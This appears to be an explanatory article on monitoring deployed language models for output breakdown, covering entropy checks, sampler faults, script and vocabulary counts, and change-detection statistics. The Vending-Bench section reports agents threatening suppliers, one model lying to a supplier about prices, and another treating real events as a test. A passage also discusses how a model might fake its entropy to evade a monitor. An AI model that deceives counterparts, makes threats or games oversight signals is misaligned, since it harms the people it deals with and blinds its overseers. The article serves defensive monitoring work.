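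*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) computes entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the most that commercial interfaces return. Using only these tokens made almost no difference to how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones in Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

In the word salad trace, entropy calculated from only the 20 probabilities the program receives would be far too low. Twenty tokens at 0.001 each contribute only 0.14 nats, against a true entropy of 6.9, so the word salad would seem more predictable than healthy prose. The program can guard against this by adding up the 20 probabilities, which total 1 in the healthy trace and 0.02 in the word salad.

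### When the software picks the wrong tokens

All of these measurements depend on the recorded probabilities being correct. A fault in the sampling software can make them wrong without the serving system detecting it.

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and a bug removes the most likely one from the list of candidates. The software rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4 and draws one of them. If it records the rescaled probabilities, the average surprise and the entropy in the log are both 0.67 nats and the average D is exactly zero, so the log looks normal. If a healthy copy of the model scored the same tokens with the original probabilities, their average surprise would be 2.98 nats, compared with 0.39 under correct sampling.

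If the software instead records the probabilities before the bug takes effect, the operator doesn't need a second copy. The logged surprise is then 2.98 nats against an entropy of 0.39 nats, and the sum of D falls by about 2.6 nats per token. The sum is therefore a very good test for this fault, although it is useless for detecting loops.

Anthropic had faults of this general kind in 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that misconfigured servers caused token generation errors that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28 and Claude Sonnet 4 until September 2. A separate compiler bug, in the step that selects the most likely tokens, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Karvonen and colleagues describe the result as a failure to sample the most likely tokens, with symptoms such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

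In February 2024, after an optimization, OpenAI's model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens and produced nonsense. Rescoring the output would probably have exposed the error too, even if the company's own logs looked normal.

Karvonen and colleagues tested rescoring on a much subtler fault. For 1% of tokens, their sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the 2 or the 32 most likely candidates. They computed the average surprise under a trusted copy of the model, pooling up to 10,000 tokens at a time. In the largest model they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reliably distinguished both versions of the fault from normal output with a false-positive rate of 1%. This kind of check suits overall traffic better than single responses, because a short response contains only a few bad tokens.

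If the operator also stores the random seed, the trusted copy can repeat the draw. Over 98% of tokens then match, and the mismatches are evidence of a fault. For some faults, such as a model running at reduced numerical precision, checking for mismatches needs a fifth to a tenth as many samples as average surprise does. The trusted copy should ideally run on the same kind of hardware, since different chips produce slightly different probabilities even when nothing is wrong.

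### Low confidence, error and breakdown

An entropy reading describes how certain the next token was. Whether the answer is true, and whether generation has gone wrong, are different questions:

| Output | Entropy | Wrong? | Breakdown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening line of a poem | High | No | No |
| Guess at an obscure date | High | Often | No |
| Invented citation | Low | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | Low | No | No |
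| Verbatim loop | Near zero | Either | Yes |
| Word salad | High, unless the recorded probabilities are wrong | Not meaningful | Yes |

Mason and Anand found that models generate fake citations with lower entropy than real ones. They explain that a citation's format is easy to produce, while a real citation requires specific details that the model may be less sure of. They also found that refusals such as "I don't know" have about the same entropy as confident correct answers.

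A broken response can contain the right answer. Ettifouri and colleagues cite a study by Lotfi and colleagues of reasoning models compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In up to 52% of their failures, these models reached the correct answer in an intermediate step but never gave it as the final answer. An alarm that stopped such a response would correctly detect the breakdown, and the software might still recover the answer from the text.

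### Estimating accuracy from entropy

Entropy may be good enough to estimate how often a model is right on a category of requests, though it is too loosely tied to error to judge single answers well. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro built a system called Entropy Sentinel to make such estimates. It records the entropy at every token of a response and summarizes the values with eleven statistics: the mean, maximum, standard deviation, five percentiles, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the sum. The full version adds six measures based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens. A small classifier uses these statistics to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, and the average of these probabilities over many responses is the estimated accuracy.

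The researchers tested it on nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of math and science problems. In one of the main tests, they trained the classifier with ten of the entropy statistics on an easy set (GSM8K) and a very hard one (OlympiadBench), then used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight sets. For eight of the nine models, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true accuracy and were off by 3 to 13 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was 0.83 and the average error was 15 points.

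The choice of training problems mattered more than the design of the classifier. After training on two hard sets, GPQA and LiveMathBench, the typical error was 26 points. Averaged over all the training sets, a much simpler method that only compares each answer's maximum entropy with a threshold had a typical error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the main version of the classifier.

The estimates for a set of problems could be accurate even when the classifier was close to chance on individual answers. Its errors on single answers were large but went in both directions, so they canceled out in the average. An operator could use the system to detect that a model is doing badly on chemistry questions, but not to decide which chemistry answers to block.

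The summed entropy was one of the best single statistics for spotting wrong answers to these problems, but it grows with the length of the response. The researchers also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and those that reached the limit were probably wrong more often. Some of the statistic's success may therefore come from length, which any customer can measure without token probabilities. The researchers compared their system with length alone only in their second experiment, on chat conversations.

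That experiment used about 1,300 turns from real chats in eleven categories, with GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge. The system learned from ten categories and predicted the judge's average score on the eleventh. For four models (Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Gemma 3), the predictions correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79 to 0.91. Predictions from length alone correlated much less strongly for three of these models, but reached 0.75 for Llama. For the other five models, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't know why the models differ.

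For Phi-3.5-Mini, the correlation in the paper between a category's average entropy and the judge's score is +0.91, so categories with higher entropy tended to score better. This is the opposite of the pattern in the math and science problems, where higher entropy usually went with wrong answers. Perhaps small models do well at open-ended writing, where many next words are acceptable, and badly at code or math, where few are. An operator who assumed that high entropy means poor quality would have ranked the categories in nearly the reverse of their actual order.

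Entropy Sentinel is also not designed to detect breakdown. It averages over thousands of responses, so a handful of loops would hardly change the result. A classifier that has learned to associate low entropy with correct answers might even rate a low-entropy loop as very likely correct. The paper recommends retraining the system whenever the serving configuration changes, because changes in temperature, prompt style or answer format can shift entropy without changing the model's capability.

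### Are token probabilities harder to fake than words?

Mason and Anand argue that entropy is more trustworthy than anything a model writes about its own certainty. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training can teach a model to sound confident whether or not it is right.
2. Entropy is a by-product of the computation that selects the tokens, so under standard training a model can't adjust it separately without affecting correctness.
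3. In practice, entropy does help to distinguish answers based on knowledge from invented ones.

There is fairly good evidence that models' wording is misleading. When the researchers asked models from four families how confident they were, the models reported the most confidence in answers they had made up. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, meaning it ranked a random good answer above a random bad one 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It is still informative, because reversing it would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72.

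The claim that a model can't adjust its entropy separately is much weaker. The probabilities and the text come from the same distribution, so if the software works, a token with a probability of 0.99 comes out 99% of the time. This ties the probabilities to the text but not to the facts, the same limitation that makes the sum of D useless against loops. A model can give a false statement a probability of 0.99, as with the invented citations in the paper's data.

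Entropy can also change while the answer stays the same. Suppose training doubled all the scores a model computes before the softmax, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would fall from 0.33 to 0.07 nats. The most probable token would not change, so with greedy decoding the model would write the same text with the same accuracy.

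If the change were the same everywhere, uncertain answers would mostly still rank above confident ones, though any fixed threshold would be wrong. A model could hide its inventions only by sharpening its probabilities mainly when it was inventing. The architecture doesn't rule this out, because the scores depend on the context. Mason and Anand leave open whether adversarial training could teach a model to do this.

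A provider can manipulate these statistics more easily than a model can. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model at reduced precision and adjusted the temperature until its average surprise matched that of the full-precision version. A check based on average surprise then did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

There is modest evidence that entropy is useful in practice. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, entropy had an AUC of 0.757 across four small models. In five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

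Mason and Anand also measured how much entropy helps someone who can check only some of the answers. With no checking, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Checking the 30% with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 90.2%. Choosing the 30% by length instead raised it to 87.6%, so a word count provided most of the benefit.

Deliberate faking is a smaller worry for a breakdown alarm, because loops and corrupted samplers are accidents. But training a model to avoid setting off the alarm would be dangerous, because it would reward anything that kept entropy between the two limits, including changes that left the text just as broken.

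## Letter case, script and vocabulary

An operator who can't see token probabilities, or doesn't trust them, can still count the letters and words in the text. Six measures are useful:

- The capital share is the number of capital letters divided by the number of letters that have a case.
- The foreign-script share is the number of letters outside the expected script divided by the number of all letters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps most scripts in ranges of their own. Thai has the numbers 3,584 to 3,711, so a program can recognize a Thai letter with two comparisons.
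- The language-identification score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a line of text is in the expected language. A common choice is fastText. It is a small trained model, so its score is not strictly an output statistic, but it costs very little to run.
- The function-word share is the share of words such as "the", "of" and "and", which mainly hold a sentence together.
- The punctuation rate is the number of punctuation marks per word.
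- The word rate is the number of responses per thousand that contain a given word. Each response counts once, so one long story about goblins can't raise the rate much.

### Capitals in Vending-Bench

Some agents in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) eventually threatened their suppliers in capital letters. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that had a $2 daily fee. The model found suppliers, ordered by email, set prices and told a second agent when to restock. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from price, weekday and weather. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes.

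Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, against $844 for a person who did the task once. But its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Many of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the model ordered a restock before the goods had arrived. The restock failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models went off in other directions:

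- Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had collapsed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept coming, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, and cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. One subject line was "FINAL 1-SECOND NOTICE: COMPLETE FINANCIAL RESTORATION OR TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION".
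- o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

Counting capitals would easily have caught Haiku's threats. In the sentence "Adrian Everett, 77 CONSECUTIVE DAYS of location fees have COMPLETELY OBLITERATED my business", 38 of the 77 letters are capitals. Sonnet's report to the FBI would have been harder to catch, because its headings are in capitals but the sentence describing the supposed crime has only one capital in 162 letters. Fifty messages later, Sonnet was still mixing headings in capitals with ordinary lines. o3-mini wrote in normal case, but its messages were nearly identical, so counting repetition across messages would have been the right check for that run.

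Backlund and Petersson did not measure letter case. They printed Haiku's emails as the clearest and most worrying example of a derailed run, and a few striking excerpts can't give a recall or false-positive rate. It is also unclear what the software should do after an alarm. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run declared its business dead and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Software that ended the run at the first despairing message would have prevented this recovery.

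If breakdown simply followed from a full context window, an operator could monitor the window instead of the text. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, but this low figure depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Part of that correlation may reflect pace, since a model that does more each day reaches both points in fewer days.

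The gap between the date a model's memory filled and the date its sales stopped is better evidence. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, on average, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. The input stops growing once the memory is full, so growing input can't have made Sonnet fail weeks later. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, so input length may still matter. But an alarm based on how full the context window was would have worked poorly for both Claude models.

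Later models do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of degradation. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, but Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

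The newer models write calmly when they misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. The sentence with the false price list has 4 capitals in 60 letters, all in normal places. Excess caution doesn't affect letter case either. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article from 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which took a supplier's closure and customers' complaints to be parts of a test. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and finished twelfth. In both cases the model was generating text normally, so a capitals alarm had nothing to detect.

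### Healthy text in capitals

The next table compares the two Claude emails with the two Grok replies from August 2026 and with three invented examples of healthy text. The invented examples are a routine message ("Your order arrived this morning, and I have put the drinks in the machine."), a sentence full of acronyms ("The FDA, CDC and NIH sent the HIV and TB data to WHO.") and a database query ("SELECT name, price FROM stock WHERE units < 5 ORDER BY price;").

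| Text | Capital share | Function-word share | Punctuation per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku's threat | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Sonnet's report to the FBI | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Grok, "match it without..." | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, "app scale designs..." | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Routine message | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Acronyms | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Database query | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The share of capitals hardly separates the threat from the acronyms or the query. A program can fix most of this by skipping code blocks and counting only whole words in capitals that a dictionary lists in lower case. It would then count "COMPLETELY" but not "NIH". It would still count "WHO", so it should also ignore words of three letters or fewer.

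Other healthy text would pass through that filter and raise an alarm. The MIT License, a standard notice that programmers attach to free software, has a paragraph in capitals that disclaims any warranty, so a coding agent that correctly adds this file to a project would trigger the alarm. So would a model that writes a poster in capitals at a user's request. The software can look for such requests in the prompt, but a user can ask for capitals without using the word, as in "make it look like a ransom note".

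The normal range also depends on the language. German capitalizes every noun, while Chinese, Thai and Arabic have no capitals, so an agent could rant in those three languages without changing its share of capital letters. For a long agent run, the simplest baseline is probably the agent's own earlier messages. Haiku's emails grew more extreme over weeks, and comparing them with its first week's emails would show the change in any language.

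The share of function words does not detect the Grok replies. It is 0.57 in the healthy message, and the two replies lie on either side of that. A phrase like "your they" is wrong because of its word order, which a count of single words ignores. Punctuation looks more promising, since neither reply has any, but both are fragments of about ten words. Over a few hundred words of prose, a complete lack of punctuation would be good evidence of a fault, though lists and tables often have little.

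### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

On August 25, 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that ran Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The company's own account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025, read here in a condensed copy), traces the fault to an optimization meant to speed up generation, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms did not have the problem.

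Two other faults overlapped with it. One was the compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. The other sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. This routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their next message was likely to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

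Anthropic's evaluations missed all this. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A typical benchmark checks whether the final answer is right, and a stray Thai word in the middle of a solution doesn't make that answer wrong. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the team identified the problems only after many reports from users.

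During the character fault, a count of foreign-script characters would have risen whether or not the final answer was right, and the software could have stored the count without showing anyone the conversation. The server's record of entropy and surprise might not have revealed the fault, because the fault made the wrong tokens more probable.

Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These run when engineers release a change, so they should catch a repeat of the August 25 misconfiguration, but they could miss a fault that appears only under real traffic. The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which would catch some of those faults.

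An alarm on single answers should count characters from unexpected scripts as well as compute their share. If an English answer has 2,000 letters and one Thai word of six characters, the foreign-script share is 0.3%. That is below a 1% limit, and a language classifier run on the whole answer will almost certainly label it English. A rule that flags any run of three or more characters from an unexpected script would catch the Thai word.

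The same rule would apply to a ChatGPT bug that inserted Arabic words into English answers, as users reported in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses*. It would not have detected Claude's routing fault, which had no such symptom. It would also have missed the problems behind complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, which Anthropic traced to a new default for reasoning effort, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning and an instruction to be less wordy. A measure of answer length might have detected the effect of that instruction.

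### Which language the answer should be in

Researchers call output in the wrong language "language confusion". *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio et al., 2024) presents a benchmark for it covering 15 languages. In one half of the benchmark, the answer should be in the language of the prompt. In the other half, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language, so a program that used the prompt's language as the expected one would be wrong in every case.

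The benchmark has three scores. Let R be the set of all responses, E_L the responses with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W those with at least one wrong word:

Line-level pass rate: LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

Word-level pass rate: WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

Combined pass rate: LCPR = 2 · LPR · WPR / (LPR + WPR)

If 8 of 100 responses have a line in the wrong language, the LPR is 0.92. If 2 of the other 92 contain a stray foreign word, the WPR is 90/92, or 0.98, and the combined rate is 0.95. Claude's character fault would have lowered the WPR and left the LPR almost unchanged.

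The benchmark identifies the language of each line with fastText, but standard tools can't do this for single words. Language models can, but not well enough. Marchisio and colleagues cite F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 79 to 86 out of 100, so they use simpler rules. In languages with a non-Latin script, they look for English words, because when the best models use the wrong language, it is mostly English. In languages with the Latin alphabet, they flag any word with a character outside the script's Unicode range, which would catch Thai in an English answer.

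Studies define "word pass rate" differently. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a training method against language confusion, defines it as the share of all words that use only the target language's characters. One Thai word in a 300-word answer then gives a rate of 99.7%, but Marchisio and colleagues would count the whole answer as a failure. Their definition is more useful for an alarm, since a user notices a single Thai word. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses.

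The baseline rate of language switching varies a great deal between models. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) finds that Llama 3 8B often switched to an unintended language, usually English, while Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 3 with multilingual training almost never did. An alarm tuned on Llama 3 8B would therefore not go off at a switching rate that would indicate a serious fault in Llama 3.1 8B.

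Translation is the obvious source of false alarms. An operator could permit any script that appears in the user's prompt, but "How do I say good morning in Thai?" contains no Thai letters, so the program also needs a list of language names. It should also ignore Greek letters in mathematics. Some legitimate requests will still trigger the alarm, such as a question about what is written on a Japanese banknote, so it may be better to log a single answer in an unexpected script than to stop it. Across all traffic, the rate of legitimate foreign text should stay fairly steady, and a fault would show up as a jump above it.

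### Mixed languages in reasoning

Script checks work much less well on a reasoning model's chain of thought. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, switched languages while solving math problems in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its responses to English prompts. With Chinese prompts, it switched about seven times per problem on average. Some of the switches were set phrases, such as "Final answer", in otherwise Chinese text. Longer reasoning contained slightly more switching. An alarm triggered by foreign script would have gone off on most responses to Chinese prompts while the model was working normally.

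Mixing languages may even help. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models on reasoning written in English except for names, quotations and key terms, which stayed in Korean. These models scored higher than versions that reasoned only in English or only in Korean. *x1* (2026), which studied models that choose which language to think in, found a small benefit where sentence-level mixing had increased, but this was only a correlation.

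Someone who reads only one of the languages can't follow mixed-language reasoning, and the foreign-script share measures how much of it they would miss. Mixing languages makes human oversight harder, but it is weak evidence that generation has broken down. An alarm for breakdown should check the final answer. If it also checks the reasoning, it needs a separate baseline for each prompt language.

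### How OpenAI found the goblins

Script checks detect characters that shouldn't be there. A change in vocabulary is harder to notice, because each word is normal and only its frequency is wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that lasted through several models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

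OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company looked again. ChatGPT was then offering a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions for the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

The habit came from training. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread beyond that style during training, as mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Some of the model's outputs containing these words also went into later training data, which made the next model more likely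 to use them.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

Nobody had been monitoring the word "goblin", because one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and no evaluation score fell. It got onto the list only because one employee had noticed it. A later search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which an engineer would probably not have listed in advance. The search found frogs too, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

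### How many responses a word count needs

OpenAI gives the relative increase but not how common the word was. Suppose "goblin" normally appears in one response in 10,000. A rise of 175% takes it to 2.75 in 10,000. An operator wants an alarm that sounds when the count is three standard deviations (three sigma) above normal, and that has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of sounding if the rise is real. For rare events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of the expected count. The number of responses needed is then:

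n = ((3√p₀ + 1.28√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new rate, and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 90% power. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.000275, n is about 86,000.

In 86,000 healthy responses, the operator expects the word to appear in 8.6, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The alarm sounds when the count reaches 18. After the rise, the expected count is 23.7, and the alarm sounds in about nine checks out of ten. The chance of a false alarm is about one in 300 per check, higher than the one in 740 that a normal distribution would give, because small counts are skewed.

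A company with millions of users collects 86,000 responses quickly, but one that serves 1,000 a day would need almost three months. Smaller changes take far more responses to detect. If "gremlin" started from the same rate, detecting its 52% rise would take about 776,000 responses.

Separate counts for each personality could have helped, depending on where the rise happened. Suppose the word started at one in 10,000 everywhere and rose only in Nerdy responses, to 78 in 10,000. An alarm that went off at two mentions in 500 Nerdy responses would be about as strict as three sigma, again with 90% power. Collecting 500 Nerdy responses would take about 20,000 responses in all, whereas a count over all traffic would need about 73,000. If the rise was proportional everywhere, as OpenAI saw in training, splitting the traffic would not have made the alarm any faster, but it would still have led the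 engineers to look at Nerdy.

A program can also count every word, so nobody has to guess which one will matter, but this causes more false alarms. With 10,000 words, each as rare as "goblin" in this example, a three-sigma limit would raise about 34 false alarms per check. A five-sigma limit would cut this to about one false alarm in every nine checks, but would need about 166,000 responses to detect the same rise with the same power.

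Some of the remaining alarms would reflect changes in what users ask about. A new fantasy film could raise the rate of "goblin" without any change in the model. Counting only responses to prompts that don't mention the word would remove many of these cases, but a request for help with a Halloween costume could still lead the model to use it.

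## Methods for detecting a change

The goblin count was one check on a fixed batch of responses, but a runtime alarm has to decide again each time a new value arrives. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of such a rule. The program turns each response, or each stretch of text, into a score. It combines the scores so far into one number, W, and the alarm sounds at

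τ = the first t at which W_t > b

The operator sets the limit b. A lower limit triggers the alarm sooner, but also more often on healthy output. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute W.

The simplest choice is to let W be the latest score, which gives a fixed threshold. This works well when a single bad value is enough to show a fault, as with a run of Thai letters in an English answer, but badly when scores are noisy. Suppose healthy scores are normally distributed and the limit is three standard deviations above their average. A healthy stream crosses the limit about once in 740 checks. If a fault raises the average by one standard deviation, each check has a 2.3% chance of crossing, so the alarm takes about 44 checks on average. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations cuts the delay to about 6 checks, but a healthy stream then gives a false alarm about every 44 checks.

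The threshold does so badly here because it uses only the latest value. Twenty slightly high values in a row are strong evidence of a change, even if none is remarkable alone.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they matter. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to inspect a production process continuously. Starting from S_0 = 0, the program computes

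S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + x_n − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches h. Here x_n is the new value and k is an allowance, which the program subtracts each time so that normal values don't add up.

Suppose the program computes a repetition score for each new stretch of text, with k = 0.3 and h = 2. In a loop with a score of 0.9, each step adds 0.6, and the alarm comes at the fourth step. The table compares this with a single spike in healthy text (0.9 once, then 0.2) and with a milder loop that stays at 0.5:

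| Step | S in the loop | S after a single spike | S in the milder loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 (alarm) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | | 0 | 2.0 (alarm) |

A fixed threshold of 0.8 would have sounded on the harmless spike and missed the milder loop completely.

The zero in the formula stops the sum from going negative during healthy steps, so a loop brings it up to 2 in four steps however long the healthy stretch before it was. Without the zero, 1,000 healthy steps at 0.2 would take the sum down to −100, and a loop would then need 170 steps to bring it up to 2.

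The right k depends on the size of change the operator wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is halfway between the healthy average and the average to be detected. Among CUSUM charts with the same average time between false alarms, a chart with this k detects that change soonest. For a rise of one standard deviation, k is therefore half a standard deviation above the healthy average. With h at five standard deviations, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 940 checks, compared with 740 for the fixed threshold, and a delay of about 10 checks, compared with 44.

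This sum only responds to rises. To detect a fall, such as the drop in entropy during a loop, the program keeps a second sum with the signs reversed.

The figures for false alarms and delay assume that each value is independent of the last, but scores from overlapping stretches of text are not. Suppose the program scores the latest 50 tokens and updates the sum at every token. A harmless refrain of 25 tokens lies wholly inside the window for 26 updates. If the score is 0.5 at each of these updates, they add 5.2 to the sum, far above the limit of 2. If the program updates only once every 50 tokens, so that the windows don't overlap, the same refrain adds at most 0.2. Updating less often makes the alarm take more tokens to respond, but it avoids counting the same text repeatedly.

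CUSUM also needs a baseline before it starts. The Page-Hinkley test replaces this with the average of the stream so far:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + x_n − x̄_n − d)

Here x̄_n is the average of all the values up to and including the new one, and d is a small allowance. With d = 0.1 and the same limit of 2, a loop scoring 0.9 after ten healthy scores of 0.2 raises the alarm at its fifth step. That is one step later than CUSUM, because the loop also raises the average. If the response is broken from the start and every score is 0.9, the average is also 0.9, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. Page-Hinkley is therefore a poor choice for a reply like Grok's in August, which was gibberish from the start. It is better suited to long agent runs, where the early messages are usually healthy and can serve as the baseline.

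The allowance and the limit still have to fit the scale of the data. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran Page-Hinkley with a software library's default settings on 10,000 simulated streams of prediction errors. In 99.6% of the streams, it raised an alarm before anything had changed. This result applies to the default settings, which Farran deliberately didn't tune, but an operator who keeps them could get the same result.

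### Comparing two windows

CUSUM, as described here, tracks an average, so it can miss faults that leave the average unchanged. Suppose healthy responses all have an entropy near 1.4 nats, and a bug makes half of them loop (near 0) and turns the other half into mild word salad (near 2.8). The average stays near 1.4. A two-sample test can detect this change because it compares all the scores in a current window with all those in a reference window.

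The most common version is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For every value x, the program computes the share of scores at or below x in each window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_current(x) − F_reference(x)|

If the reference scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the current ones are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the gap is widest at x = 0.2. Four of the five reference scores lie at or below that value, but only one of the five current scores does, so D = 0.6. A gap this large often arises by chance with five scores in each window, but would be overwhelming evidence of a change with a hundred in each. In the entropy example, D is about 0.5.

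In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on the scores of four moderation classifiers, models trained to judge whether text is harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 more, most of them harmful. In 732 of 800 runs, the first alarm came after the change, and in the other 68 it came before. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

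These were large changes, since nearly all the traffic switched at once or seemed to. In Leong's simulations, CUSUM did much better than the KS test on small changes. When 12% of the scores came from the changed distribution, CUSUM detected every case after about 88 steps, while the KS test detected 55% of them and took about 1,400 steps. The KS test uses each window separately, so a small excess doesn't build up across windows. The comparison favors CUSUM somewhat, because every detector started at the exact moment of the change. Leong also got contradictory results for CUSUM's false alarms on more varied traffic, and did not resolve them.

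A detector can compare each window of outputs with a fixed reference recorded when the service was known to be healthy. This reveals slow drift, but the reference gradually goes out of date. Comparing each window with the one just before it avoids this problem but misses any drift slow enough that neighboring windows look alike. An operator can run both comparisons, since each takes almost no compute.

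### Evidence as a bet

A standard two-sample test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one check out of twenty when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, an operator who runs one every day has a 51% chance of a false alarm within two weeks and should expect about 18 in a year. Farran points out that any such test will eventually give a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it.

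E-processes solve this problem by treating the monitoring as a bet. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each score arrives, it stakes part of the money on the score being higher than normal. The version in Ettifouri and colleagues tracks the money as

E_n = (1 + λ(a_1 − μ₀)) × (1 + λ(a_2 − μ₀)) × … × (1 + λ(a_n − μ₀))

Here a is their combined alarm score, μ₀ is the healthy baseline and λ sets the size of the bet. If healthy scores average no more than μ₀, the program can't expect to make money while the output is healthy. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance that it ever gets rich by luck:

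P(E_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ

If the output stays healthy forever, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 20 units, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, even if the program checks after every token.

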